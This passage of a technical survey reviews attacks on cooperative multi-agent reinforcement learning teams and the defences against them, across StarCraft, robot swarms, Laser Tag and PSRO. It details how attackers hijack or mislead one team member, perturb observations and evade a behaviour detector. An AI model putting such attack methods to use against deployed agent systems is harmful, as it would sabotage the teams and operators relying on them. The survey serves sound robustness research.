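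The main limitation of *PATROL* is its scope. A presentation on *SUB-PLAY* lists it with research on fully observable contests between two players. Its equilibrium argument relies on the victim losing whatever the attacker gains. Without that condition, an equilibrium may offer no protection. In the small cooperative game from Lauffer and colleagues, playing A and C is an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff of 1. If the partner switches to E, the victim gets −1. A self-interested partner wouldn't switch, because it would also be worse off, but a hijacked partner would.

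A developer can make any such game zero-sum by giving the attacker the negative of the victim's reward, as Liu and colleagues do. The guarantee then holds again, but it is useless in this cooperative game because every victim policy does equally badly when the attacker picks E. With a budget below 1, the victim's choice of policy matters again, because the victim must also do well in the steps when its partner cooperates.

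The restriction to two players is harder to remove. Liu and colleagues can treat several hijacked agents as one attacker if a single party controls them with a joint policy, but they leave independent attackers with their own goals to future work. A team also can't simply act as a single player when each agent sees only part of the state, because its members have to decide without knowing what the others know.

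## Cooperative teams with a compromised member

The members of a cooperative team train together, so each member's policy fits what the others usually do. For example, moving forward works for a simulated soldier because its teammates fire at the same enemy. An attacker who takes over one member can withhold this help. The attacker can also lead the others into mistakes, because they still respond to that member as they did in training.

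Most of the teams below use centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent has only its own partial view to act on, even when a teammate is hostile. Many of these teams use QMIX, an algorithm that gives each agent a network to estimate the value of its own actions. Another network combines the values of the chosen actions into an estimate of the team's return.

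### What a hostile teammate takes away

In the game below, two robots earn points for moving boxes. The victim picks a row, its teammate picks a column, and the team receives the points shown in that cell.

| | Teammate lifts | Teammate does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the heavy box together | 10 | 0 |
| Carry a light box alone | 4 | 4 |

The best team policy is to lift the heavy box, which earns a reward of 10. A hijacked teammate can reduce the reward to 0 by doing nothing. If the victim knew about the hijacking, it would carry the light box instead and earn 4. A better policy can therefore recover 4 of the 10 lost points, but the other 6 cannot be recovered without the teammate's help.

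More generally, let $V(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})$ be the team's return when member $i$ follows $\pi^i$ and the rest follow $\pi^{-i}$. If an attacker controls member $i$, the most that the rest can guarantee is

$$\max_{\pi^{-i}}\min_{\pi^i}V(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\;\le\;\max_{\pi^i,\pi^{-i}}V(\pi^i,\pi^{-i}).$$

An optimal team policy lacks the protection that an equilibrium policy has in a two-player zero-sum game. Judging a defence by how close it brings an attacked team to its normal score is also unfair, because even the best possible defence may leave the team far below that score. Ruling out self-sabotage, as Lauffer and colleagues do, avoids this problem but does not cover hijacked members.

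*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) describes a simulated swarm of ten robots whose task was to gather in one place. With ordinary training, they learned to huddle tightly and wait for stragglers, which works when every straggler is on its way. When an attacker kept one robot away, the others waited for it indefinitely, although they could have gone after it.

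How much a team can recover in StarCraft is less clear. The same researchers reported that a single hostile unit made their battles unsolvable, so they gave the team extra units, such as nine marines against eight. But Lee and colleagues trained a team of eight marines that won 88 percent of its battles after losing a random member at the start. Either a hostile marine does far more damage than an absent one, or better training methods could win the battles reported as unsolvable.

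### Making one member act against its team

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) believed their paper, *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, was the first to study attacks on cooperative teams. Their attacker picks one agent in advance and can alter what that agent observes, but cannot control its actions directly. The attacker therefore has to work out which actions would hurt the team most, then alter the agent's observations so that it takes them.

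Lin and colleagues find the harmful actions by training a policy for the chosen agent that minimizes the team's reward. They keep the teammates' policies fixed and train with deep Q-learning, a standard single-agent method. The result is an adversarial policy in the usual sense, with the teammates as its victims.

Choosing the action with the lowest estimated value in QMIX's own networks is simpler, but it did less damage. Those networks learn from agents that choose the highest-valued actions, so their estimates are poor when a team member misbehaves. An action that looks bad for the agent at one moment may also do little harm to the team over the whole battle.

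Some harmful actions are hard to induce because the agent strongly prefers another one. Lin and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the attacker's training loss,

$$L=\sum\big[(y-Q(o,a))^2+\lambda d^2\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary Q-learning error, the gap between the attacker's estimate $Q(o,a)$ and a target $y$ computed from the reward that followed. In the second term, $d$ is the difference between the agent's value estimates for its preferred action and for the action the attacker is trying to induce. The penalty steers the attacker toward actions it can induce, and the attacker can limit its attacks to the time steps that matter.

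The attacker then searches for a small change to the agent's input that produces the chosen action. Changing one number at a time works badly. For example, raising the agent's own health reading tends to shift the values of all its actions in the same direction, without changing their ranking. The attack therefore changes two numbers together, and takes larger steps if smaller ones fail. This search requires the agent's network weights or a copy trained to imitate the agent.

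In StarCraft, the attack lowered the team's reward from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9 percent to 0. On average, it changed the input by as much as moving about four of the 96 input numbers across their full range would.

The drop to zero is less dramatic than it sounds, because Lin and colleagues give a figure of 3.4 percent, apparently also a win rate, for a member that acts at random. Most of the victories would have disappeared even if that member had merely become useless. The experiment shows how much the team needed every member, but it doesn't separate the effect of active sabotage from the loss of a member's help.

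### Misleading the rest of the team

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* trains a hijacked team member to push its teammates into bad decisions, not just to stop helping them. The attacker controls one agent but cannot choose which one, alter the other agents' observations or inspect their networks. It uses the full game state during training but only its own agent's observations afterwards.

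The attacker needs a measure of how strongly it affects each teammate. An obvious candidate is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $a^\alpha$ be the attacker's action, $a^\nu$ the teammates' current actions and $\hat a_i^\nu$ the predicted next action of teammate $i$. In state $s$, the mutual information between the attacker's action and that teammate's next action is

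$$I(a^\alpha;\hat a_i^\nu\mid s,a^\nu)=H(\hat a_i^\nu\mid s,a^\nu)-H(\hat a_i^\nu\mid s,a^\alpha,a^\nu),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty.

An attacker can score well on this measure without influencing anyone. For example, if it always moves in the direction its teammates are about to take, its action predicts theirs perfectly. Because the teammates' policies are fixed and the attacker's is not, the attacker can conform to them more easily than it can influence them. The method therefore drops the second entropy term, which rewards conformity, and bases its measure of influence on the first.

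An attacker that merely influences its teammates may cause them to act better. A separate reinforcement learning agent therefore picks a target action for each teammate at each step. It learns which combinations of actions make the team fail over the long run, and the attacker is rewarded for moving its teammates toward those targets. The attack of Wu and colleagues did not use such targets.

The researchers tested the attack in StarCraft II and on simulated robots in which different agents control different joints. They also trained it in simulation and ran it on a swarm of physical robots, and they describe this as the first successful attack of its kind.

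### Choosing whom to attack during play

Both of these attacks stay with one agent for the whole game, even if it is far from the fighting or already dead. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdapAM, which picks a new agent at every step. One network chooses the agent based on the state of the game, and another uses the state and that choice to select the harmful action. Both networks learn from a reward equal to the negative of the team's.

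Like Lin and colleagues, they alter the agent's observation to induce the harmful action, but without using the agent's network weights. They record what the team's agents observe and do, and train substitutes to imitate them. They then compute the smallest change to the observation that makes the agent's substitute take the harmful action, and feed the altered observation to the real agent.

In a battle with eight marines, AdapAM reduced an ordinary team's win rate from 100 percent to 0. Adversarial minority influence reduced it to 25 percent, and the attack by Lin and colleagues reduced it to 32 percent. Lin and colleagues had reported a win rate of 0 in their own setting, so an attack's strength depends on the battle and the implementation.

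AdapAM was also harder to detect. Chen and colleagues ran an existing detector that predicts each agent's usual actions and flags departures from them. In the marine battle, the detector scored 0.77 against adversarial minority influence and 0.59 against AdapAM, where 1 is perfect detection.

AdapAM's "black-box" label needs qualification, because during training the attacker may take full control of any agent's actions and the network that chooses the targets sees the whole state of the game. AdapAM disturbs only one agent at a time but can reach all of them over a full battle, which makes it a broader threat than a single hijacked member. In the two largest StarCraft battles, an older attack that disturbs every agent's observations at random did slightly more damage than AdapAM.

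Attacks on individual members are still improving. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disturbs the observations of one unit in a five-unit QMIX team. Its attack lowered the team's reward more than several earlier attacks did, including one designed for cooperative teams.

### Evolving a population of attackers

ROMANCE, a defence that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, trains the team against a varied population of attackers, which should keep it from preparing for only one kind of attack. The attackers change members' actions and evolve during training, and each can attack on only a limited number of steps. They look for actions with low estimated value and, according to Lee and colleagues, learn the critical moments to attack.

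Chen and colleagues also ran their attacks on teams trained with ROMANCE. In each cell of the table, the first number is the win rate of an ordinary QMIX team and the second is the win rate of a ROMANCE team.

| Game | No attack | Lin and colleagues | Adversarial minority influence | AdapAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 9 mixed units | 100 / 91 | 25 / 29 | 17 / 19 | 0 / 0 |
| StarCraft, 8 marines | 100 / 94 | 32 / 37 | 25 / 22 | 0 / 0 |
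| StarCraft, bane_vs_bane | 100 / 90 | 43 / 38 | 36 / 33 | 22 / 24 |
| StarCraft, 27 marines against 30 | 94 / 84 | 47 / 45 | 39 / 37 | 28 / 29 |
| Football, counterattack | 100 / 91 | 6 / 13 | 5 / 6 | 0 / 0 |
| Football, three against one | 100 / 98 | 21 / 23 | 16 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| Average | 99 / 91 | 29 / 31 | 23 / 22 | 8 / 9 |

On average, the defence lowered performance by 8 percentage points without an attack and raised it by at most 2 under attack. Against adversarial minority influence, an attack that controls a team member directly, the ROMANCE teams did no better than the undefended ones.

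The test is harsher than the threat ROMANCE was built for. ROMANCE prepares a team for attacks on a limited number of steps, but all three attacks struck at every step, and two of them work through observations rather than actions. Its teams may well do better against an attacker that strikes only occasionally. But an attacker who controls a member for a whole game can strike at every step, and these results give little reason to expect ROMANCE to protect a team in that case.

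### Working out who is compromised

In the box game, the victim doesn't know which kind of teammate it has. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li et al., 2023) makes this uncertainty part of the game. Each agent keeps a belief about which teammates are compromised, updates it as they act, and chooses its own actions accordingly. It can then rely less on a teammate that behaves abnormally while still cooperating with the others.

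Suppose one teammate in ten is hijacked, and a hijacked teammate never lifts. If $p$ is the probability that this one is hijacked, lifting the heavy box pays $10(1-p)$ on average, so the victim should switch to the light box once $p$ exceeds 0.6. Suppose also that a loyal teammate strays from its usual path 5 percent of the time and a hijacked one 50 percent of the time. After seeing the teammate stray once, the victim should put $p$ at

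$$\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.05}\approx0.53,$$

which still favours the heavy box. If the teammate strays again, $p$ rises to 0.92, and the victim should work alone.

A clever attacker would follow the usual path and refuse to lift only when it mattered. Teammates' beliefs about who is compromised limit this attacker too, because it must either cooperate or reveal itself, but they can't undo the damage from the first time it refuses. These beliefs are also better suited to attacks in which the same member stays compromised. AdapAM can attack a different agent at every step, so evidence about the last target does little to identify the next one.

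### Defences that failed against new attackers

Any subset of a team might be compromised, so a team of $N$ agents has $2^N-1$ possible combinations with at least one hostile member, or 1,023 for ten robots. Covering every combination takes a lot of training, so many methods use shortcuts.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* tests four defences. M3DDPG, ROMAX and ERNIE treat all of an agent's teammates as possible adversaries that deviate somewhat from their normal behaviour. ROM-Q trains the team with different members turning hostile. The researchers froze each trained team, then trained a new attacker to control each member in turn. All four defences performed well against the adversaries from their own training but failed against the new ones.

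According to the researchers, if every teammate may deviate a lot during training, the agents learn to expect so little help that they stop cooperating, while small deviations don't prepare them for a real takeover. They say ROM-Q spreads its training over so many combinations that its attackers stay weak, so the team learns to beat only weak ones.

The StarCraft test may have been unfair to M3DDPG, which was designed for continuous actions such as motor forces. The researchers adapted it by adding small disturbances to the probabilities of StarCraft's discrete actions. Larger disturbances prevented the team from learning to cooperate at all. However, the swarm task has continuous actions, and the attacker misled M3DDPG's robots there too.

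The researchers' own method, MIR3, trains without any attackers. A hostile member can mislead its teammates only through what they observe, so agents that react less to their observations should be harder to mislead. MIR3 replaces the reward $r_t$ with

$$r_t-\lambda I(h_t;a_t),$$

where $I(h_t;a_t)$ is the mutual information between what the agents have seen and done so far, $h_t$, and their next actions, $a_t$. If it is zero, the agents ignore everything they see. The weight $\lambda$ therefore has to be small. In one StarCraft battle, a $\lambda$ above 0.0005 ruined the team's performance with and without an attacker.

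The paper's proof does not fully support calling this provably robust. The theorem concerns a quantity $J$, the sum of the team's normal return, its average return under the worst attacks, and terms for how random the policy is. It states that $J$ is at least the sum of the penalized rewards above. If rewards are never negative and actions are discrete, this holds trivially, because everything in $J$ besides the normal return is zero or more and the penalty only lowers the other side. The inequality would hold even if the penalty did nothing for an attacked team. If an attack can make rewards negative, the inequality can fail, because the proof drops the reward earned under attack. The researchers acknowledge that the bound may be loose and that it relies on a strong assumption about which histories occur.

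The experimental evidence is stronger. MIR3 withstood newly trained attackers better than all four competing methods in six StarCraft battles. On ten real robots in a two-metre arena, it earned 14 percent more reward than the best of them. In the simulated swarm, the robots chased the one that stayed away. MIR3 also added little training time. Each round of swarm training took 0.63 seconds, compared with 0.61 for the undefended method and 1.57 to 2.82 for the competing methods.

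Training against attackers may still work in teams despite these results. The researchers did not test ROMANCE or the Bayesian defence, and they concede that explicit attackers may work better when a team faces only a few possible threats. A team in which only one member can be hijacked would be such a case.

### When a member sends false messages

Adversarial training also failed in teams whose members share information. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that receives one message from each teammate, and some of the messages are false. The attacker can write anything in the false messages, and the agent doesn't know which ones are false.

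Adversarial training alternated between training an attacker that controls two of the messages an agent receives and training the agent to resist it. The tests used one game where nine agents search for food and another where ten distributors manage their stock. Against newly trained attackers, the adversarially trained agent was no more robust than one with no defence, and both sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages.

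Sun and colleagues conclude that the agent couldn't adapt to arbitrary changes in several messages at once. This is plausible because there are far more possible false messages than an agent can encounter in training. But training that alternates between the agent and the attacker can also cycle without converging, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

In their alternative, the agent learns to act on a random sample of $k$ messages, with no attacker present. After training, it works out what it would do for every possible sample of that size, treats each result as a vote, and takes the most common action. For continuous actions, such as acceleration, it takes the median.

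In the food game, the agent gets eight messages, which form 28 possible samples of two. If two messages are false, 15 pairs contain no false messages and 13 contain at least one. An action with more than 13 votes must therefore have a vote from at least one pair without false messages. The median requires such pairs to be in the majority, and 15 out of 28 is just enough. With samples of three, only 20 of 56 would contain no false messages, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

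In the experiments, the voting agent did about as well with one or two false messages as with none. With three, the guarantee no longer applies, but the agent still did better than the others. Voting may not be the main reason, because in the food game with two false messages, an agent that acted on one random pair of messages without voting also did much better than the undefended agent. Both messages in such a pair are honest 54 percent of the time, so relying on fewer messages seems to account for part of the protection.

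The method guarantees only an action that some honest pair would recommend, which may still be a poor one if two messages carry too little information. The median can also fall between two sensible choices. If some honest pairs suggest swerving left around an obstacle and others suggest swerving right, the median may be to drive straight into it. The method works best when teammates report overlapping information, because a vote may discard a true warning that only one of them could give. It also protects only against a hijacked member's reports, not its actions.

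### Practising with a divided team

More recent defences return to training with attackers but change the attackers' goals. The Wolfpack attack, published in 2025, hits one agent after another to spread disruption, and its accompanying defence, WALL, trains a team against it. Largely the same researchers, Lee and colleagues, followed it in 2026 with the attack that splits a team into two groups and weakens the links between them.

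They argue that the usual attackers depend too much on the team's own value estimates. QMIX's estimates are unreliable for actions that the team rarely takes, as Lin and colleagues had also noticed, so an attacker that seeks the lowest estimated value often makes an agent move back and forth to little effect. The new attacker chooses actions that reveal as little as possible about what the other group is doing. In a battle between marines, this means retreating, which leaves the other group to fight alone.

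Training starts with a QMIX team that has already trained normally for a million steps, and continues for ten million. At the start of each episode, the method picks a random group of up to half the team and hides that group and the rest of the team from each other. At each step, it also replaces the group's actions with some probability. The team keeps learning with QMIX under these conditions. Once the team wins often enough, the method raises the maximum probability of replacing actions, so attacks become more frequent only as the team becomes able to handle them.

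The trained teams learned to make up for missing help. When an attack left one marine exposed, a healthier one moved up to hold the front line. When the attacker drove a medical unit away from the fight, wounded soldiers went to find it and then returned.

Lee and colleagues tested nine training methods in six StarCraft battles, against random disturbances and four designed attacks. Teams trained against Wolfpack, as in the researchers' own previous defence, or against disturbed observations often did well against the attack they had trained on but much worse against the new one. The defences described earlier had the same weakness. Teams trained against the new attack did best overall, including against other kinds of attack.

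One random member was also removed at the start of a battle. The table shows teams' win rates after training with different ways of disturbing the same observations.

| How training disturbed the observations | Eight marines | Mixed team with a medical unit |
|---|---|---|
| Blanked them out | 88% | 89% |
| Added random noise | 78% | 72% |
| Added changes chosen to mislead | 39% | 78% |

Part of this success may come from how closely the test resembles the training. In the StarCraft benchmark, the inputs describing a teammate are zero when it is dead or out of sight, and blanking out an input also sets it to zero. A team trained with hidden teammates has therefore already seen much of what it will see when one is missing. The training is less similar to facing a hostile teammate that stays in view and moves deceptively, because the inputs describing that teammate are not blanked out.

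Teams can also lose coordination without an attacker. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) searches for starting positions in which the agents' estimates of the team's future reward disagree. In most of its tests, these positions exposed more failures than positions found by random or genetic search. The teams' wins against other attacks suggest that practice with broken coordination helps in general, and this finding makes that more plausible.

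For the final tests, Lee and colleagues generated the attacks with different random seeds from those used in training. This guards against a team memorizing particular attackers, but a stronger test would be to train a new attacker against each finished team, giving it full control of one member and training it only to make the team lose. The methods compared with MIR3 appeared robust until they were tested against that kind of attacker.

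## Training against many attackers, and transfer to new opponents and environments

A developer can test a defended victim against the attackers it trained with, against attackers from a separate training run, against new attackers trained to beat the finished victim, or in a changed environment with no attacker. Researchers may describe success in any of these tests as robustness, but a victim can pass one and fail another.

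*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an attacker controls the wind. If the attacker always blows from the north, the robot learns to push north against the wind and does well. In another training run, the attacker may have learned to blow from the south. If the robot then faces that attacker, pushing north helps to topple it, because it has never trained in a south wind.

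Suppose the robot then trains with both winds and learns to walk through either. An attacker trained against this robot might discover that the robot needs a moment to shift its weight, and reverse the wind at that moment. Attackers from other runs had no incentive to learn this trick, because a steady wind was enough to beat their victims. A robot that could withstand any wind might still slip on ice.

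An attacker newly trained against the finished victim only approximates the best response. It may miss a weakness that an attacker from another run exploits, so the easier tests are still worth running.

A changed environment is a separate problem. Let $T$ be the transition function in training and $T'$ the changed one. Resistance to attackers carries over to $T'$ if the rewards stay the same and some permitted attacker policy $\pi_\alpha$ could have imitated the change:

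$$T'(s'\mid s,a_\nu)=\sum_{a_\alpha}\pi_\alpha(a_\alpha\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_\nu,a_\alpha).$$

If an attacker could have imitated the change in environment, the victim earns at least as much reward in the new environment as against its worst attacker. Otherwise, training against attackers gives no guarantee about its reward there, though it may still help.

Several defences described earlier passed only the easiest test, which is resisting the attacker they were trained against. The runner that Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned lost to a new attacker, and so did the four team defences tested alongside MIR3.

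### Three attackers instead of one

Vinitsky and colleagues trained simulated robots against a population of attackers, a method they call RAP. The attackers act only by adding a disturbance to the robot's motor commands, like the noisy attacker of Tessler and colleagues. The commands range from −1 to 1, and an attacker can add or subtract up to 0.25.

The wind example also shows why one attacker may not be enough. The usual attacker network has no memory and adds fresh random noise at each step. If it picks a wind direction at random 100 times in a row, most of the gusts cancel, and the average push is typically about a tenth of full strength. The robot needs to prepare for wind that blows at full strength in one randomly chosen direction for the whole walk. A single network of the usual type can't produce this wind without favouring one side, but two networks can if one always blows from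 the north and the other always blows from the south.

RAP starts with several attackers whose networks have different random weights. It picks one at random for each training episode. The robot learns from every episode, while each attacker learns only from the episodes it was picked for. The attackers aren't rewarded for differing from each other, but Vinitsky and colleagues expect them to become different because once the robot learns to resist one kind of disturbance, the attackers gain by finding another.

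They then swapped attackers between training runs with different random seeds. Robots trained against one attacker did well against their own attacker but very badly against those from other runs. Robots trained against three attackers did well against both.

Another possible explanation is that the robots withstood the swap because the attackers were weak. The total amount of training was the same in both cases, so each of the three attackers had only about a third of the practice. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their main argument against it is that the robots trained against three attackers also did better in changed environments, where the strength of the attackers no longer matters.

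The table shows the average rewards in those environments over ten training runs. Hopper has one leg, Half-Cheetah has two and Ant has four. In one set of tests, the researchers changed the mass of the torso and the friction of the whole body, and in the other they gave some body parts high friction and others low friction. Domain randomization, a common alternative to training against attackers, trains the robot in many versions of the simulator. Here those versions covered the same range of masses and frictions as the first set of tests.

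| Robot and change | No attacker | 1 attacker | 3 attackers | 5 attackers | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass and friction | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, friction by body part | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah, mass and friction | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-Cheetah, friction by body part | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
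| Ant, mass and friction | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| Ant, friction by body part | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The tests that vary friction by body part are fairer, because the researchers had used the mass and friction tests to choose their training settings. On these fairer tests, training against three attackers instead of one raised Hopper's reward by 75 percent, and training against five raised Half-Cheetah's by 13 percent. Ant's reward rose 2 percent with three attackers and did not rise with five.

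Domain randomization did best on Hopper and Ant, but on Half-Cheetah it did about a third worse than ordinary training. The robot had learned to do well at low friction by sacrificing performance everywhere else. When the researchers trained it on a range with higher friction, domain randomization came out ahead. Training against attackers avoids this sensitivity to the chosen range and doesn't require the designer to know which properties of the environment might change.

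It is somewhat surprising that the attackers helped so much, because they can't imitate many of these changes. Suppose a worn motor delivers half the force that the robot commands. When the robot commands 1, an attacker would have to subtract 0.5, twice its limit, to produce the same effect. It would also need to observe the command before choosing its own action. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that more powerful attackers, with direct control over the simulator's dynamics, might improve transfer further.

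Adding more attackers did not always help. With Hopper, performance in the tests by body part rose until the population reached three, then generally declined as it grew to the maximum of eleven. The researchers suspect that each attacker had too little training but did not confirm this. Kuutti and colleagues saw the same pattern with their largest population of attacking drivers.

### New attackers in Laser Tag

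The "new adversaries" in Vinitsky and colleagues' tests came from other training runs, so none had trained against the robot it faced. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran a harder test by freezing each victim and training new attackers against it. Their attackers are also separate players with their own moves, as in the original work on adversarial policies.

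Their method trains one agent, the future victim, against $n$ opponents that differ only in their random starting weights. Training alternates between improving the opponents against a frozen victim and improving the victim against all the frozen opponents. Each opponent gets as many training steps as the victim, so adding opponents doesn't leave them undertrained, as may have happened in RAP. However, this requires training $n+1$ policies.

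Czempin and Gleave reason that a future attacker will learn in much the same way as these opponents, so it will probably resemble one of them. They also expect that, if the opponents are varied enough, the victim will find it easier to learn one generally sound policy than to memorize a separate response to each.

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and try to hit each other with a beam of light. Each sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. A hit gives the shooter a point and takes one from the other player. The game is symmetric, so an attacker with an average score above zero is beating its victim. Czempin and Gleave trained five victims by each method for 25 million steps, then trained three attackers against each victim for 50 million steps.

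Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat victims trained by self-play. Training victims against a population of opponents raised this number, and a population of 80 nearly doubled it. The returns diminished as the population grew from 20 to 40, 60 and 80.

The defence delayed the attackers, but those that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. Against self-play victims, the attackers' average score peaked at around 20 million steps and then fell, so by 50 million steps the self-play victims looked more robust than the population-trained ones.

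This late advantage of self-play is probably of little use to a developer, because an attacker can save its policy when it performs best and use that copy whatever happens in later training. Czempin and Gleave attribute the attackers' late decline to unstable training. They also found that self-play victims varied widely in how hard they were to beat. A developer who trains only one victim by self-play may get one that is easy to beat, and population training reduces that risk.

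The value of a delay depends on how the attacker gets access to the victim. An attacker with a copy of the victim can train for 30 million steps in a simple game almost as easily as for 15 million. But if the attacker has to play through an online service that limits the number of games, doubling the steps could make the attack impractical. Czempin and Gleave think the defence may stop attackers with few resources but probably not a sophisticated attacker such as a nation-state.

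### Simple Push and the useless messages

Their other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, one of which is the target. Only the defender knows which one. The aggressor scores by staying close to the target and keeping the defender away from it, so it has to watch the defender for clues about which landmark is the target.

The attack of Gleave and colleagues failed in the ordinary version of this game, but it worked after Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which each player sends one of 50 symbols to the other at every step. The symbols don't affect movement or scoring, and a perfect player would ignore them because its opponent has no reason to help. An attacker playing the defender got almost twice the return of an ordinary defender, but one playing the aggressor needed about 20 million training steps just to match an ordinary aggressor. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the aggressor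 is easier to fool because it depends on what it observes about its opponent, whereas the defender already knows the target.

The attack also worked with 100 symbols but failed with 10. Because the game stays the same, this is stronger evidence that large inputs make victims vulnerable than the earlier comparison between humanoid and ant robots. It still does not isolate the effect of input size, since a larger channel also gives the attacker more signals to choose from.

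Training the aggressor against two opponents was enough to protect it from new attackers that had trained for as long as it had. It did about as well against them as a victim trained through self-play does against its usual opponent. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 opponents gave no clear further improvement. Attackers that trained for twice as long slightly outperformed the aggressor.

Czempin and Gleave think the number of opponents needed depends more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on how many states it has. Simple Push has only a handful of strategies, while Laser Tag allows many ways to move, hide and shoot. A complicated video game with few sensible strategies might therefore need a smaller population of opponents than a small game with many.

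Two games are not enough to establish this, especially since the tested population sizes did not overlap (the smallest in Laser Tag was 20 and the largest in Simple Push was 16). Czempin and Gleave also point out that the channel may have been unusually easy to defend against. A self-play victim can learn to trust the symbols of its only opponent, but two opponents may use the same symbol in different ways, which would teach the victim to ignore the symbols. In that case, two opponents were enough because the game had one artificial weakness, and the result is little evidence about games in general.

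### Adding a best response at each round

Random starting weights are an inefficient way to produce varied opponents. Suppose a game has 50 equally likely kinds of attack and each opponent settles on one independently. With 20 opponents, a given attack has a 67 percent chance of being missing from the population, and with 80 opponents the chance is still 20 percent. In practice, the opponents influence each other because they train against the same victim, but none of them trains specifically to find attacks the others have missed.

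Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, add opponents for this purpose. An oracle is any procedure that finds a best response, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a way to handle games with too many strategies to list, by working with a small subset that represents the game well.

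*Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) describes the procedure. Each player starts with a small set of policies. The algorithm plays every policy of one player against every policy of the other and records the average results in a table. It then finds a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to these policies, which gives each policy a probability. It trains a best response for each player against the other player's mixture and adds it to that player's set. The algorithm then repeats these steps with the larger sets.

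In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with only rock, the best response is paper. Once both have rock and paper, the equilibrium of the restricted game is to play paper every time, and the best response is scissors. Once both have all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no response gains anything. PSRO stops here instead of cycling through the three moves because it keeps the old policies.

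| Policies in the set | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Its exploitability | Lowest exploitability of any mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows what *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) calls population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the policies in the set can achieve. With rock and paper, the best mixture plays rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds, and loses an average of 1/3 to its worst opponent. The equilibrium of the restricted game is much worse, because the restricted game leaves out scissors. A larger set can therefore contain a safer mixture that the algorithm doesn't choose. A developer who stops PSRO early may get a policy as exploitable as the one it started with.

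If the game is finite and the best responses are exact, PSRO eventually reaches an equilibrium. In each round, either some player gains by adding a policy that was not in its set, or no player can gain and the mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game. This can take a very long time, because even a game with ten states and three actions has 59,049 policies that pick a fixed action in each state.

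With neural networks, the guarantee depends on the quality of the trained responses. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* notes that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data to train each response and may not find a good one. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) notes that researchers also have to rely on trained responses to estimate exploitability in larger games. If training fails to find a winning response, PSRO appears to have finished although a weakness remains. Similarly, the chess agent of Timbers and colleagues looked safe when its attacker never learned to win.

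Each round of PSRO resembles the test with newly trained attackers, except that the attacker joins the population afterwards. Czempin and Gleave suggest that PSRO might match the benefit of their method with less computation. PSRO also changes what the developer deploys, because it produces a mixture of policies and the agent has to pick one at random before each game. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that used only one policy from the final mixture would lose every game to the right opponent.

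### From one kind of disturbance to another

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined whether cooperative teams that withstand one type of disturbance (noisy sensors, misbehaving members or changes in the environment) also withstand the others. They trained teams without any disturbance on 18 tasks involving robot hands, groups of quadrotor drones, traffic signals and power grids, using three common algorithms and varying the training settings.

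They then tested the teams under 13 kinds of disturbance. Six affected observations and six affected actions. Within each group, the disturbances were random, chosen to do the most immediate harm, or learned by an attacker. Half of these twelve disturbed every agent a little, and the other half disturbed one agent more strongly. The thirteenth changed properties of the environment such as mass or velocity. They ran 82,620 experiments in total, including tests of recovery and repeated training runs.

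For each pair of disturbances, Li and colleagues measured how strongly a team's performance under one correlated with its performance under the other. The correlation was significantly weaker when the disturbances were of different types, such as one on observations and one on actions. It was also weaker when one affected a single agent and the other the whole team. They conclude that robustness doesn't generalize across types of disturbance or across the number of agents affected.

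The direction of this result is credible, but Li and colleagues overstate it by describing the different types as uncorrelated. Their statistical test shows only that correlations are lower between types than within a type. The test also seems to count pairs more than once. Its published figures imply 156 correlations in one comparison and 144 in the other, but 13 disturbances form only 78 pairs, and the 12 that affect either one agent or all agents form only 66. Double counting makes results look more certain than they are, which matters most for the comparison between one agent and all agents because it was only just significant.

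These teams had also not been trained against attackers, so the correlations don't directly show whether a trained defence transfers. Results from other work fit the conclusion better. Teams trained with EIR-MAPPO to withstand disturbed actions were still vulnerable to disturbed observations. M3DDPG failed against a single hostile team member, and ROMANCE failed against attacks through observations.

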